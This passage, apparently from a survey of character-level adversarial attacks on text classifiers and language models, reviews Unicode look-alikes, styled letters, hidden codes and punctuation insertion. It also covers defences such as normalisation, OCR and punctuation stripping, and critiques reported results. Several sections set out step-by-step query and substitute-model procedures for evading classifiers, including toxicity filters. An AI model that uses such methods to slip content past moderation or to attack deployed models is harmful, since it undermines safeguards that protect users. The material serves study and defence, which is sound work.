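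Six university staff and students tried to retype the original sentences. Even with 80% of the characters eligible for replacement, they recovered at least 93% of all characters on average, whichever set the program used. They reproduced 75% of the sentences perfectly with the easy set and 72.5% when the sentences were unaltered. They got slightly more individual characters wrong with the easy set, perhaps because those sentences happened to contain more quotation marks, which people were more likely to miscopy. The sample was small, but the task was demanding because they had to recover the exact text, not just its label.

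The models did much worse. With 40% of characters replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on all fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. People found the accented letters far easier to read than the second set, but both sets harmed the models equally.

Toxicity classification was the least affected task. Its AUC fell by 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters, but this understates the damage, because even random guessing would lower the AUC by only about half. When VIPER replaced a more realistic 10% of characters, 24.1% of the toxic comments got a lower toxicity score. Eger and colleagues count any decrease as a success, even one too small to change the label, so this figure is not comparable with the success rates of other attacks.

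The effect depended on which words were altered here too. In 55% of the successful cases, the replacements altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms. Altering the offensive word in one comment cut its total score across six kinds of toxicity from 3.29 to 0.11, while adding an accent to "he" in another comment barely changed the score.

### Bold, circled and squared letters

Unicode also contains complete alphabets of bold, script, circled and squared letters. Mathematicians need some of them, and social media users decorate their names and posts with them. Readers see these as ordinary letters in an unusual style, but they reach a tokenizer as rare characters.

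In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026) restyled text with five such variants and tested it on current large language models. Performance across several tasks fell by between 29% and 92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by between 6% and 88.5% on the closed Gemini and GPT models. These figures are not attack success rates. The range for the closed models is too wide to conclude that styled text defeats them in general.

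*Style Attack Disguise* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates and query counts for two versions of a similar attack. The light version ranks the words on the attacker's own computer by how much each contributes to the sentence's meaning and how badly restyling breaks up its tokens. It then restyles more and more words until the label changes or it reaches 25 queries. The strong version restyles every word and submits the text once. The first two columns of the table show success rates on film reviews with five possible ratings, and the last two on posts labelled by emotion.

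| Attack | Reviews, DistilBERT | Reviews, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 30.4% | 20.9% | 35.1% | 29.4% |
| Light | 44.5% | 42.1% | 41.2% | 58.0% |
| Strong | 87.1% | 76.6% | 67.8% | 82.6% |

The light version averaged fewer than four queries per text, compared with 12 to 32 for TextBugger. DistilBERT's WordPiece tokenizer turns unrecognised styled letters into the unknown token, so restyling a word affects DistilBERT the way a misspelling affected DeepWordBug's original targets. RoBERTa's byte-pair tokenizer instead breaks these letters into many small pieces.

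The light version succeeded on 88% to 99% of texts against three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the strong version did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully restyled text prompts the model to work out the original wording, whereas a few restyled words only confuse it. They counted only answers in the required format, so the success rates leave out an unknown number of texts.

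They don't report a test with readers. Their similarity scores, about 0.80 for the strong version, can't replace one. Restyling changes no words, so a score well below 1 shows that the sentence-encoding model has trouble with styled letters too. People may also find some of the styled text hard to read. One of the styles uses regional indicator symbols, which software combines in pairs to make flags. C followed by A is the code for Canada, so "cat" may appear as a Canadian flag and a T unless something separates the letters.

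### Unicode normalisation

Unicode defines standard ways of converting equivalent characters to a single form. NFC joins a letter and a separate accent into one character. NFKC does this too, and also replaces many styled characters with plain ones, so a bold or circled "a" becomes an ordinary "a".

NFKC normalization works well against the styles it covers. In a benchmark by Altıntaş and colleagues, styled text reduced accuracy more than any other kind of change, by a relative 53% on average. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, the only one of the 14 that applies NFKC, lost just 11%.

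But NFKC misses many of the characters in this section. It doesn't turn regional indicator symbols into letters, or a Cyrillic a into a Latin one, because Unicode treats these as different characters, not as styles of the same one. It also keeps accents, so most of Eger and colleagues' easy set would get through. Where it works, it discards distinctions that some writers need. "x²" becomes "x2", which matters in mathematics, and a language model whose tokenizer applies NFKC can't produce styled text.

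Undoing look-alikes from other alphabets requires a separate table of replacements. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of easily confused characters, and Boucher and colleagues took their look-alikes from one of them, so a defender with the same list could reverse those edits. But applying the list to every text would corrupt Russian text, because many ordinary Cyrillic letters look like Latin ones. A filter could instead convert only words that mix alphabets, but it would miss a word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

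Eger and colleagues tested a broader rule that replaces every non-standard character with the standard one it most resembles. The rule restored performance almost completely on accented text but slightly reduced it on unaltered English, which contains some foreign names and words.

### Stripping the hidden codes

Deleting zero-width characters before tokenization reverses the invisible-character edit. Replacing them with ordinary spaces doesn't work, because "father" would become "fat her". For the reordering and deletion edits, the filter has to apply the codes before removing them. Stripping the direction codes from the bank transfer example without applying them first would leave the account number as 4321, the version the attacker wanted the model to receive.

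Some languages need invisible characters. Persian writers put a zero-width non-joiner between a prefix and the rest of a word, as in many common verb forms, so that the letters don't join but no space appears. Removing it produces a misspelling, and replacing it with a space splits the word. A classifier trained on text cleaned the same way may still work, but one trained on correctly spelled Persian would receive ordinary messages with errors in them. A filter that rejects every text with direction codes would reject legitimate messages that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English. Some emoji also depend on zero-width joiners.

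### Reading the text as an image

A defender could instead render the text as an image, as it would appear on screen, then read it with optical character recognition (OCR) and pass the result to the model. Boucher and colleagues tried this with their translation examples. It stopped all the invisible, reordering and deletion edits and most of the look-alikes, but lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2% because OCR makes mistakes.

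The attacker in that test had not prepared for OCR. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of search against the OCR and classifier together. They added accents and similar marks to letters, which changed the rendered image as well as the character codes. IBM's toxicity classifier, protected by Microsoft's TrOCR, got 87.6% of comments right without an attack, below 50% with two added marks, and 31.8% with five.

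People were much more accurate. When 194 crowd workers judged six of the sentences that had fooled the protected classifier, between 93.8% and 99.0% of them answered correctly on each sentence. The researchers picked these short sentences by hand, so longer or more heavily marked texts might be harder.

The paper recommends deleting combining marks, the codes that add an accent to the preceding letter, and says that this fully stops the attack. The suggested filter covers one block of 112 codes, and the experiments used only marks from that block. By the paper's count, Unicode has 256 combining marks, so an attacker could try those outside the block. The filter also leaves letters with a built-in accent, such as é, unchanged unless the defender first splits them into a letter and a mark.

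Removing accents from text would change the meaning of some words. In Spanish, "año" means "year" and "ano" means "anus", so a toxicity filter that strips accents could flag a New Year's greeting.

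## Punctuation inserted inside words: the 2023 study

An apostrophe inside a word splits it for a tokenizer, much as a zero-width space does. Readers can see the apostrophe, but a filter can't safely delete it because words like "don't" need one. Dots inside insults had already fooled Perspective in 2017. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (2023), Formento, Foo and colleagues tested which marks do the most damage, where in a word to put them, and how to defend against them.

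They attacked four language models of the same generation (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and XLNet) and two small models, a CNN and an LSTM. The texts came from five datasets. MR contains single-sentence film reviews, and SNLI and MultiNLI contain entailment pairs. In QNLI the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. Each test used 500 texts, so one percentage point is five texts.

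### What an apostrophe does to the tokens

One negative review in the study ends with "the movie is without intent". When the attacker changed "without" to "withou't", BERT labelled the review positive.

By default, Hugging Face's version of BERT's tokenizer first splits the word at the apostrophe. WordPiece then cuts each fragment into the longest pieces it can find in the vocabulary. The table shows the likely result for two of the study's examples.

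| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| without | without |
| withou't | with, ##ou, ', t |
| red chair | red, chair |
| r'ed c'hair | r, ', ed, c, ', hair |

Instead of "without", the model receives pieces that begin with "with", which means nearly the opposite. That may be why a single edit was enough. In the other example, the punctuation mark splits "chair" so that one of the pieces is "hair". An inserted letter also splits a word, but the later pieces are marked with ##. A piece that follows a punctuation mark has no ##, so "hair" looks exactly like the ordinary word.

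The fragments depend on where the punctuation mark goes. "Ch'air" would give the model "air" instead of "hair", so an attacker has good reason to try every position inside a word.

### Searching for the best gap

The study's main attack, built with the TextAttack toolkit, follows DeepWordBug's procedure but inserts punctuation marks instead of editing letters. It needs access to the classifier's scores, which Formento and colleagues call "gray-box" access.

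The attacker ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, then works down the ranking until the label changes, skipping one-letter words and very common ones. For each word, the attacker inserts each permitted mark into each gap between letters, one at a time, and queries the classifier with every version. The attacker keeps the version that lowers the classifier's score most, or the original word if none lowers it, and rejects any version whose similarity score is below 0.8.

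A word of L letters has L − 1 gaps. If the text has n words and the attacker may use k different marks, the total number of queries is

Q = 1 + n + k · Σ (Lᵢ − 1)

where the sum runs over the words the attacker tries to edit. For "without" and two marks, testing every gap takes 12 queries. For a 19-word review in which the attacker edits four seven-letter words, the total is 1 + 19 + 2 · 24 = 68. To save queries, the attacker can pick one gap at random instead of testing them all.

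### Results against BERT

With apostrophes and hyphens allowed, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%, a success rate of 79%. It used about 75 queries per review and changed 18% of the words, or three to four words in an average review. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, reduced accuracy further, to 9.4%, but used 119 queries. The table compares the two attacks on all five datasets.

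| Dataset | BERT before | After punctuation attack | Queries | After TextFooler | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 83.8% | 17.4% | 75 | 9.4% | 119 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 9.6% | 51 | 12.2% | 76 |
| SNLI | 91.2% | 7.2% | 39 | 14.0% | 64 |
| QNLI | 91.2% | 24.4% | 115 | 22.6% | 169 |
| QQP | 90.4% | 45.2% | 61 | 42.2% | 117 |

On every dataset, the punctuation attack used about a third to a half fewer queries than TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. It was also more effective on both entailment datasets and, when Formento and colleagues allowed only a few candidates per word, on film reviews. TextFooler did better once it had many synonyms to choose from.

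Neither attack did very well on QQP. Formento and colleagues suggest that breaking a word can easily make two matching questions look different but rarely makes two different questions look the same. If so, the attack works mostly in one direction, much as DeepWordBug was better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at making spam look legitimate.

An attacker can also combine marks with synonyms. Letting TextFooler use both lowered BERT's accuracy from 12.2% to 4.2% on MultiNLI and from 14.0% to 3.2% on SNLI. Formento and colleagues also added marks to SememePSO, an attack that replaces words with others sharing some unit of meaning and improves a whole population of candidate texts at once. On film reviews, SememePSO alone reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.0% with about 4,950 queries per text. With marks added, it reduced accuracy to 6.0% with about 990. The marks don't account for the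 whole drop in queries, because the combined attack also used a population of 5 instead of 60 and ran for 2 rounds instead of 20.

### Better characters, or more attempts?

Formento and colleagues conclude that attacks work better with punctuation marks than with letters. Some of their evidence is in the table, which shows classifier accuracy on film reviews after each attack. "Letter edits" means TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug.

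| Classifier | Before | Letter edits | Apostrophe in a random gap | Apostrophe in the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 76.6% | 34.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| LSTM | 77.0% | 29.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| BERT | 83.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% | 19.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| XLNet | 87.0% | 43.4% | 47.4% | 20.2% |

BERT's accuracy was 19.6% under the apostrophe attack and 43.2% under the letter attack, but most of the difference came from the apostrophe attack trying more positions. It tested every gap between a word's letters, while the letter attack tested only four random misspellings of each word. With the apostrophe in a random gap, accuracy was 39.0%.

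The other datasets confirm this. In 12 of the study's 15 model-dataset pairings, apostrophes did more damage than letter edits when the attacker tested every gap. When the attacker picked a gap at random, apostrophes did more damage in only four. But the random version is at a disadvantage because it tests one candidate per word, while the letter attack tests four.

For the CNN and the LSTM, testing every gap raised the number of queries from about 26 to about 43 without improving the attack. One would expect this if both models read whole words and turn any word with a stray apostrophe into the unknown token.

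Formento and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the attacker inserted only one type of character. They tried each letter of the alphabet and several marks, keeping the number of queries and the share of altered words the same. Against BERT on film reviews, a full stop lowered accuracy by 6.1 points more than the average letter did, a comma by 5.3, an apostrophe by 3.1 and a hyphen by 1.1. The letters b, l, n and x did slightly more damage than the hyphen, although they write that all four marks did more than any letter. On QQP, 25 of the 26 letters did more damage to BERT than the apostrophe. Marks seem to have a small advantage over letters on most tasks, but none on QQP.

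Full stops and commas did the most damage in this comparison, but apostrophes and hyphens are more useful to an attacker because they belong inside ordinary words. Formento and colleagues counted 922 apostrophes and 718 hyphens inside words in the film reviews, but only 17 slashes and a handful of brackets. A defender can delete full stops from the middle of words with almost no effect on ordinary text, but deleting apostrophes would also change many legitimate words.

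The most damaging mark also varied by task. For BERT it was the comma on MultiNLI and the full stop on SNLI. A mark may therefore do more than break up a word. The earlier *Special Symbol Attacks On NLP Systems* (Formento, Ng and Foo, 2021) found that some symbols carry information about a classifier's task although they mean nothing to a reader. Inserting them into a sentence can push the classifier towards a particular label, and adding them to the TextFooler attack improved it on three sentiment datasets and on fake-news detection. The unknown token had a similarly misleading association with spam in the Enron emails.

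### Inserting marks without any queries

Formento and colleagues took a simpler attack, "intrude", from Zéroe, a benchmark that Eger and Benz presented in *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020). The benchmark collects character edits that people can usually read past, such as removing vowels, typing a neighbouring key, or spelling a word as it sounds. Intrude selects each word with probability p, then inserts a symbol into each gap between the selected word's letters with the same probability. It picks one symbol at random for each word, as in "h}ar}m}less", and never queries the classifier.

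Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa at three attack strengths. On entailment pairs, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 76.0% at p = 0.2, 52.3% at 0.5 and 34.7% at 0.8, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Intruding symbols and look-alike characters were the two most damaging edits on all three of their tasks. They think the symbols are so damaging partly because they make RoBERTa split the text into many more tokens. A long text may then exceed the model's maximum length and have its end cut off.

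In the 2023 study, Formento and colleagues chose one mark in advance and used it everywhere. They also tested versions with mixed marks and with mixed letters. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews, which was 83.8% before the attack, and the average similarity score at the highest strength.

| Inserted characters | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Similarity at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophes | 77.8% | 68.2% | 47.8% | 1.00 |
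| Full stops | 78.4% | 66.8% | 50.0% | 0.91 |
| Commas | 77.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% | 1.00 |
| Hyphens | 79.2% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Mixed marks | 77.6% | 61.6% | 44.0% | 0.69 |
| Mixed letters | 78.6% | 68.2% | 50.4% | 0.62 |

At p = 0.8, four of the six rows are close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The differences among those four are weak evidence of which characters work best, because BERT had hardly anything left to recognise. Hyphens lowered accuracy much less. BERT may have learned from ordinary text to recognise words despite hyphens, but the study does not explain the result.

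Querying the model makes the attack much more effective. Scattering apostrophes through most of the words in a review left BERT with 47.8% accuracy, while the score-access attack left it with 17.4% by inserting one well-placed mark in each of three or four words.

### What a defender can do

Formento and colleagues tested several options for a defender, using BERT and the film reviews. The table shows how much each option lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews, and BERT's accuracy when the attacker tests an apostrophe in every gap.

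| Defence | Points lost on unaltered text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% |
| Delete all punctuation | 2.6 | 81.2% |
| Delete all punctuation and retrain | 0.6 | 84.7% |
| Delete marks inside words | 1.2 | 82.6%, or 19.6% if the attacker adds a space |
| Delete marks inside words, except apostrophes and hyphens | 0 | 19.6% |
| Grammar checker | not measured | 65.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.2 | 23.4% |

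Deleting all punctuation turns "withou't" back into "without", so inserted marks have no effect. But it also turns "we'll" into "well" and removes question marks, which is presumably why a model trained on punctuated text loses some accuracy. The loss ranged from 0.4 points for BERT on SNLI to 4.4 points for the CNN on film reviews.

Retraining on text without punctuation recovers most of this loss. On film reviews, BERT then scored 84.7%, compared with 85.3% after the same amount of further training on punctuated text. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The loss was 1.4 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 on SNLI. Deleting punctuation and retraining seems by far the best of the options for a classifier of this kind, provided the task doesn't depend on punctuation.

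The model that Formento and colleagues call "secured" is protected only against inserted punctuation. An attacker can still split a word with a space, which was TextBugger's most effective edit against Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers.

Adding a space also defeats a filter that deletes marks only inside words. If the attacker writes "withou' t", the apostrophe is at the end of a fragment, so the filter keeps it, and BERT's tokenizer still produces the same tokens as for "withou't". A filter that keeps all apostrophes and hyphens doesn't reduce accuracy on the film reviews, but the attacker can use those two marks.

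The study used LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject texts that were not grammatical enough. It stopped comma insertions almost completely, leaving BERT's accuracy at 80.0%. Apostrophes and hyphens got past it more often, lowering accuracy to 65.6% and 66.8%, while letter edits lowered it only to 77.8%. The checker helped less elsewhere. On MultiNLI, apostrophes still cut accuracy from 82.8% to 42.6%.

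On film reviews, grammar checking reduced the success rate of the apostrophe attack from about 77% to 22%, so Formento and colleagues overstate their case when they write in their abstract that it "does not mitigate" the attack. A better objection is that they never measured how grammar checking affects honest users. Many genuine reviews and comments contain grammatical mistakes, and a website that rejected them all would lose a lot of legitimate writing.

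For adversarial training, the researchers enlarged the training data by 20% with altered reviews and trained BERT for four rounds. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 17.0% to 23.4% for apostrophes and from 29.4% to 36.8% for hyphens. The LSTM gained about two points. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed.

Eger and Benz had much better results with the same general method. Training RoBERTa on entailment pairs with intruding symbols raised its accuracy at p = 0.8 from 34.7% to 80.8%. Training it on every other kind of edit in the benchmark still raised accuracy to 61.1%. The results probably differ because Eger and Benz placed their symbols at random, and a model can learn to cope with typical damage. Formento and colleagues' attacker instead searched the retrained model for positions where a symbol still caused an error. A defence tested only on random edits may therefore look far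 stronger than it is.

### Reading the altered words

To test whether people can read such text, Formento and colleagues adapted the Test of Word Reading Efficiency, which clinicians use to help diagnose dyslexia. Two adults read four lists of 36 words aloud as fast and accurately as they could, with a one-minute limit per list. Three of the lists had characters inserted at random with p = 0.8.

| List | Words per minute | Error rate |
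|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | 0% |
| Apostrophes | 63 | 1.4% |
| Mixed marks | 33 | 6.2% |
| Mixed letters | 7 | 71.4% |

Inserted apostrophes slowed the readers by about a quarter, while inserted letters made the words almost unreadable. The 71.4% error rate on the last list matches five errors in seven words, so the readers apparently got about two words right.

Two readers are far too few to estimate reading speed precisely, though the gap between 63 and 7 words a minute is too wide to be an accident. The greater problem is that the main attack inserts one character into a word, while the test, at p = 0.8, inserts one into most of the gaps between letters. In the study's example, inserted letters turn "financially" into "fdiunlavnyckiwaulvlwyv", which nobody could read quickly. So the result doesn't show that "withou't" is easier to read than "withoukt".

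The test also compares one repeated apostrophe with a mixture of letters, so part of the difference may come from the repetition. The list of mixed marks was harder than Eger and Benz intended in their Zéroe benchmark. They repeat one symbol within each word, but the 2023 study's version can put a different symbol in every gap, as in "f)i^n>a]n{c-i{a}l*l{y". This change accounts for some of the apostrophe's lead over "Zéroe".

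In a separate test, two students, both native English speakers, judged 100 film reviews that the main attack had altered to fool BERT. They gave 98% of the reviews the correct label and rated all of them as similar to the originals. This is much more relevant evidence that inserting apostrophes and hyphens leaves the label intact, though it again comes from only two people.

The students also rated grammar from 1 (many mistakes) to 5 (no mistakes). The paper reports an average of 3.14 for the original reviews and 4.43 for the altered ones. These numbers are probably swapped, since stray apostrophes should not improve grammar. Even with the numbers corrected, the ratings would be hard to use because the raters disagreed. Their agreement was 0.459 for the originals and −0.004 for the altered texts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Formento and colleagues accept that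 the grammar ratings are unreliable and say that people will easily notice the inserted marks.

### A similarity score of exactly 1

Reviews with inserted apostrophes or hyphens had an average similarity score of 1, compared with 0.87 for letter edits and 0.82 for TextFooler. Formento and colleagues take this as evidence that the marks preserve meaning. But an encoder that ignored apostrophes would also give a score of 1, even if the marks changed the meaning.

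In the random attack with p = 0.8, commas in most of the gaps between letters still gave a score of 1.00, while full stops gave 0.91. A reader would find "f,i,n,a,n,c,i,a,l,l,y" no closer in meaning to the original than "f.i.n.a.n.c.i.a.l.l.y", so the difference must come from how the encoder handles the two marks. The simplest explanation is that it removes commas before it looks up the words.

The encoder was Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. In a forum thread, *What exactly is considered as OOV for the Universal Sentence Encoder Transformer* (Modi, 2019), Daniel Cer, one of its developers, explained that the large version has explicit entries for about 200,000 words and assigns every other word to one of 400,000 additional vectors. If the encoder treated "withou't" as an unfamiliar word or split it at the apostrophe, it would use different vectors from the one for "without", and the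 score would almost certainly fall below 1. A score of exactly 1 therefore suggests that the encoder deletes the apostrophe first. This isn't conclusive, because TextAttack loads the standard version by default, and that version may work differently.

According to *Let's Eat Grandma*, systems that turn sentences into vectors generally treat punctuation as unimportant and either remove it or give it a fixed token. The title illustrates the risk, since "Let's eat, grandma" and "Let's eat grandma" mean very different things. Punctuation inside words occasionally matters too. An apostrophe turns "hell" into "he'll" and "shed" into "she'd", and a system that deletes apostrophes could not detect either change.

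*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* reports that encoders of this type also have trouble recognising antonyms, and attributes this to training mainly on unlabelled text. The students' 98% is therefore better evidence of preserved meaning than the perfect similarity score.

The attacker had to keep the score above 0.8, which also affects the comparison between punctuation and letter edits. Inserting an apostrophe never lowers the score, so the limit didn't restrict the punctuation attack. Letter edits do lower it, so the attacker had to give up on some reviews whose classification a few more misspellings might have changed.

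The LSTM results suggest that this mattered. In the random attack, which has no similarity limit, apostrophes and letter edits lowered the LSTM's accuracy by amounts within 0.2 points of each other at every strength, as they should if the model turns both kinds of altered word into the unknown token. But in the score-access attack, the LSTM's accuracy was 29.2% against letter edits and 19.2% against apostrophes. The similarity limit is the most plausible cause of that gap, and it probably explains some of the apostrophe's greater effect on BERT too.

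## One punctuation mark changed between words

A comma added between two words gives the classifier the same words plus one extra token, whereas an apostrophe in the middle of "without" breaks that word into pieces. In *Punctuation-level Attack* (2023), Wang, Du and colleagues tested how often changing one mark between words alters a classifier's answer. Their attacker may insert, move, delete or replace a single punctuation mark but may not change any word.

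The main example comes from CoLA, a collection of English sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or unacceptable. In the example sentence, the words "even though the courts didn't actually find" interrupt a statement that most people probably consider Klaus guilty of murder.

| Operation | Sentence | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most people probably consider, even though … find, Klaus guilty of murder. | acceptable, 99.7% |
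| Insert | … Klaus guilty, of murder. | unacceptable, 96.6% |
| Move | Most people probably, consider even though … | unacceptable, 93.0% |
| Delete | Most people probably consider even though … | unacceptable, 84.4% |
| Replace | … didn't actually find， Klaus guilty … | unacceptable, 98.8% |

The comma in the last row is a full-width comma, a separate character used in Chinese and Japanese text. An English reader sees a comma with slightly too much space around it. It is a look-alike character of the kind Boucher and colleagues used, and NFKC normalisation would undo the edit. Four of the eight marks that changed labels most often were full-width.

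### Counting the candidates

The number of ways to change one mark depends on how many tokens the text has (n), how many of those are punctuation marks (t) and how many different marks the attacker may use (k). If the apostrophe in "didn't" counts as part of its word, the full example has 15 words and three marks, so n is 18 and t is 3. The average counts that Wang and colleagues report imply that k was 36.

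| Operation | Candidates | Example sentence | Average CoLA sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | k · n | 648 | 363 |
| Replace | k · t | 108 | 41 |
| Move | n · t | 54 | 12 |
| Delete | t | 3 | 1.15 |

These are slight overcounts, because replacing a comma with a comma changes nothing.

A second insertion makes the search far larger. A sentence of ten tokens has k²n(n + 1) = 142,560 ways to insert two marks one after the other. A greedy attacker, who keeps the best first insertion and searches only for a second, needs 360 + 396 = 756 attempts. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out a factor and would give 378.) But the attacker has to know which first insertion came closest to working, and with label-only access every failed attempt looks the same. Wang and colleagues kept to single edits for a different reason, to make the attack harder to notice.

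### Picking one candidate with a substitute model

Even 363 queries for a ten-token sentence may be too many for a real service. Wang and colleagues wanted an attacker with label-only access to submit just one altered text, so they moved the search onto the attacker's own computer. It works as follows:

1. Send a collection of texts to the target classifier, record the labels, and train a substitute model to give the same labels. The substitute was a BERT model with a few extra layers.
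2. Run the original text through the substitute once to get a vector for the whole text, E_text. Run each punctuation mark through it once to get a vector E_punc, which the attacker can reuse for every later text.
3. Give each position in the text a fixed vector, E_pos, made of sine and cosine values. This needs no model at all.
4. Represent each candidate by adding the parts together. For an insertion, the sum is E_text + E_pos + E_punc. For a move, the attacker subtracts the vector of the old position and adds that of the new one.
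5. Have a second, smaller classifier compare each sum with E_text and estimate how likely the edit is to change the label. Submit the candidate with the highest estimate.

For an average CoLA sentence, this replaces 363 runs of a large model with one run, followed by 363 additions and 363 runs of a small classifier. The additions and small-classifier runs still grow with the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues describe the computation as constant, which is true only of the large model's runs.

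The sum is a crude description of an altered sentence. It encodes that a comma was inserted in the seventh position, but not which words are next to it. The second classifier has to get that information from a vector that describes the whole sentence.

Wang and colleagues also call the method a "zero query" attack, which is true only of the text under attack. The attacker has to query the target to get labels for training the substitute. The second classifier needs more labels, because it learns from edits that did or did not change the target's answer. CoLA's training set has 8,551 sentences, so labelling all of them once would take 8,551 queries before the first attack. Wang and colleagues don't report the actual number. As with Lowd and Meek's list of good words, the attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of texts, as long as the company doesn't replace the model.

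### Every insertion, or one best guess

Wang and colleagues tested six classifiers on three tasks: CoLA, QQP (the question-matching task from the apostrophe study) and WANLI (entailment pairs that human workers and a language model produced together). The table shows how often the label changed when the attacker submitted only the best guess and when they could try every candidate.

| Task and classifier | Insertions per text | Best-guess insertion | Any insertion | Any deletion |
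|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, ELECTRA | 363 | 67.4% | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| CoLA, XLM-R | 363 | 28.8% | 93.7% | 5.9% |
| QQP, first DistilBERT | 958 | 14.7% | 47.2% | 6.0% |
| QQP, second DistilBERT | 958 | 8.7% | 48.2% | 7.0% |
| WANLI, RoBERTa | 1,161 | 8.4% | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| WANLI, DeBERTa | 1,161 | 15.3% | 80.1% | 9.0% |

In the text, Wang and colleagues attribute the 90.8% and 93.7% to a "single-shot" attack, but their results table lists both figures under exhaustive search and gives 67.4% and 28.8% for a single attempt.

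The higher figures still describe a possible attack. Trying every insertion requires only label access, because the attacker just needs to see whether the label has changed. This takes up to 363 queries for an average CoLA sentence, well within the 1,000 that Chen and colleagues allowed their label-only attacks, but up to 1,161 for an average WANLI pair, which is over that limit. An attacker who can make a few queries also does much better than one with a single attempt. On 63.6% of CoLA sentences, at least one of the five best guesses changed XLM-R's answer.

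Deletion had little effect because CoLA sentences average only 1.15 punctuation marks, so in most of them the only possible deletion is the final full stop. On CoLA, replacement changed the label of 74.6% of sentences for ELECTRA but only 20.2% for XLM-R. One likely reason is that XLM-R's tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which turns a full-width comma back into an ordinary one.

The rates also differ slightly from the usual attack success rates. Every CoLA percentage corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 1,043, the combined size of CoLA's two development sets (90.8%, for instance, is 947 sentences). The count must therefore include sentences that the classifier had already got wrong, and changing the label on one of those corrects it. This matters most on WANLI, where a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained for a later test got only 67% of the unaltered pairs right.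 A classifier with low confidence in many of its answers will also change them more easily.

The main comparison lacks a simple baseline, the success rate of an insertion chosen at random. A separate count gives some idea of that rate. Averaged over all positions, operations and classifiers, the question mark changed the label most often, 13.3% of the time. The best-guess insertion succeeded 23.9% of the time on average over the same six classifiers, but only 15.2% without ELECTRA. The comparison is rough because the 13.3% covers all four operations, not just insertion. Still, on most of these classifiers the elaborate selection may have done little better than inserting a question mark in a random place.

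Single punctuation edits had mixed results compared with other attacks. Wang and colleagues limited DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack to changing one word, but gave them access to the classifier's scores. On CoLA, the best of the three attacks changed ELECTRA's answer on 35.9% of sentences, about half as many as the best-guess insertion. On WANLI, BERT-Attack succeeded on 23% and 27% of pairs, well above the rate for any single punctuation edit, though it used more than 30 queries per text.

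The same edits also disrupt models that are not classifiers. Wang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for "a professional photograph of an astronaut riding a triceratops". When they added a full stop after "astronaut", the triceratops disappeared from the picture.

### Does a stray comma change the right answer?

One misplaced comma almost never changes the correct label of a film review. But a CoLA classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable, and a misplaced comma may be a good reason to label it unacceptable.

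Moving a mark shows the problem most clearly. The only mark in most CoLA sentences is the final full stop, so a move usually puts it inside the sentence. "They can sing." becomes "They can. sing", which a classifier is arguably right to reject. Wang and colleagues found a move that changed the label for about 80% of sentences, with only 12 candidates.

By CoLA's own definition of acceptability, the classifier should still accept "Klaus guilty, of murder". Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took their sentences and labels from linguistics publications. They were interested in what native speakers know without instruction, so they left out sentences that break only "prescriptive" rules, which people learn at school, such as not ending a sentence with a preposition. Punctuation rules are also of this kind, so the misplaced comma is a writing mistake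 that does not make the sentence unacceptable.

The reply is only partly convincing, because punctuation is sometimes the only written sign of a construction. One of CoLA's acceptable sentences is "I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl." The comma is the only written sign of the pause and change of tone that would separate "my father" from the rest in speech. In the Klaus sentence, the two commas mark off an interruption, and without the first, the reader has to work out where the interruption began.

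People disagree about the acceptability of even the original sentences. Warstadt and colleagues asked five doctoral students in linguistics to judge 200 of them, and on average the students agreed with the published label 86.1% of the time. Their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Finding out how many of the altered sentences remain acceptable would require judges like these, and Wang and colleagues did not use any. They call their edits imperceptible because the similarity scores are above 0.98, but such scores are weak evidence for punctuation edits, as Formento and colleagues' perfect scores for apostrophes showed.

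Some of the errors on CoLA must still be real. Linguists called roughly 735 of the 1,043 sentences (about 70%) acceptable. Even if an insertion changed the label of every one of those, at least 200 of ELECTRA's 947 changes must have been on sentences that linguists had rejected. An extra comma seldom repairs a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason, so the classifier was usually wrong when it changed its label for one of these from "unacceptable" to "acceptable".

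*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) describes an attack that replaces tokens with others whose vectors are close by. It changed "terry delighted." to "terry delighted;", which flipped the classifier's label from unacceptable to acceptable. The new label is wrong, because a semicolon doesn't supply the missing object. The attack also changed "i walk and dana runs" to "i walk, dana runs", which the classifier labeled unacceptable, as many English teachers would. The paper acknowledges that altered CoLA sentences are unlikely to be acceptable.

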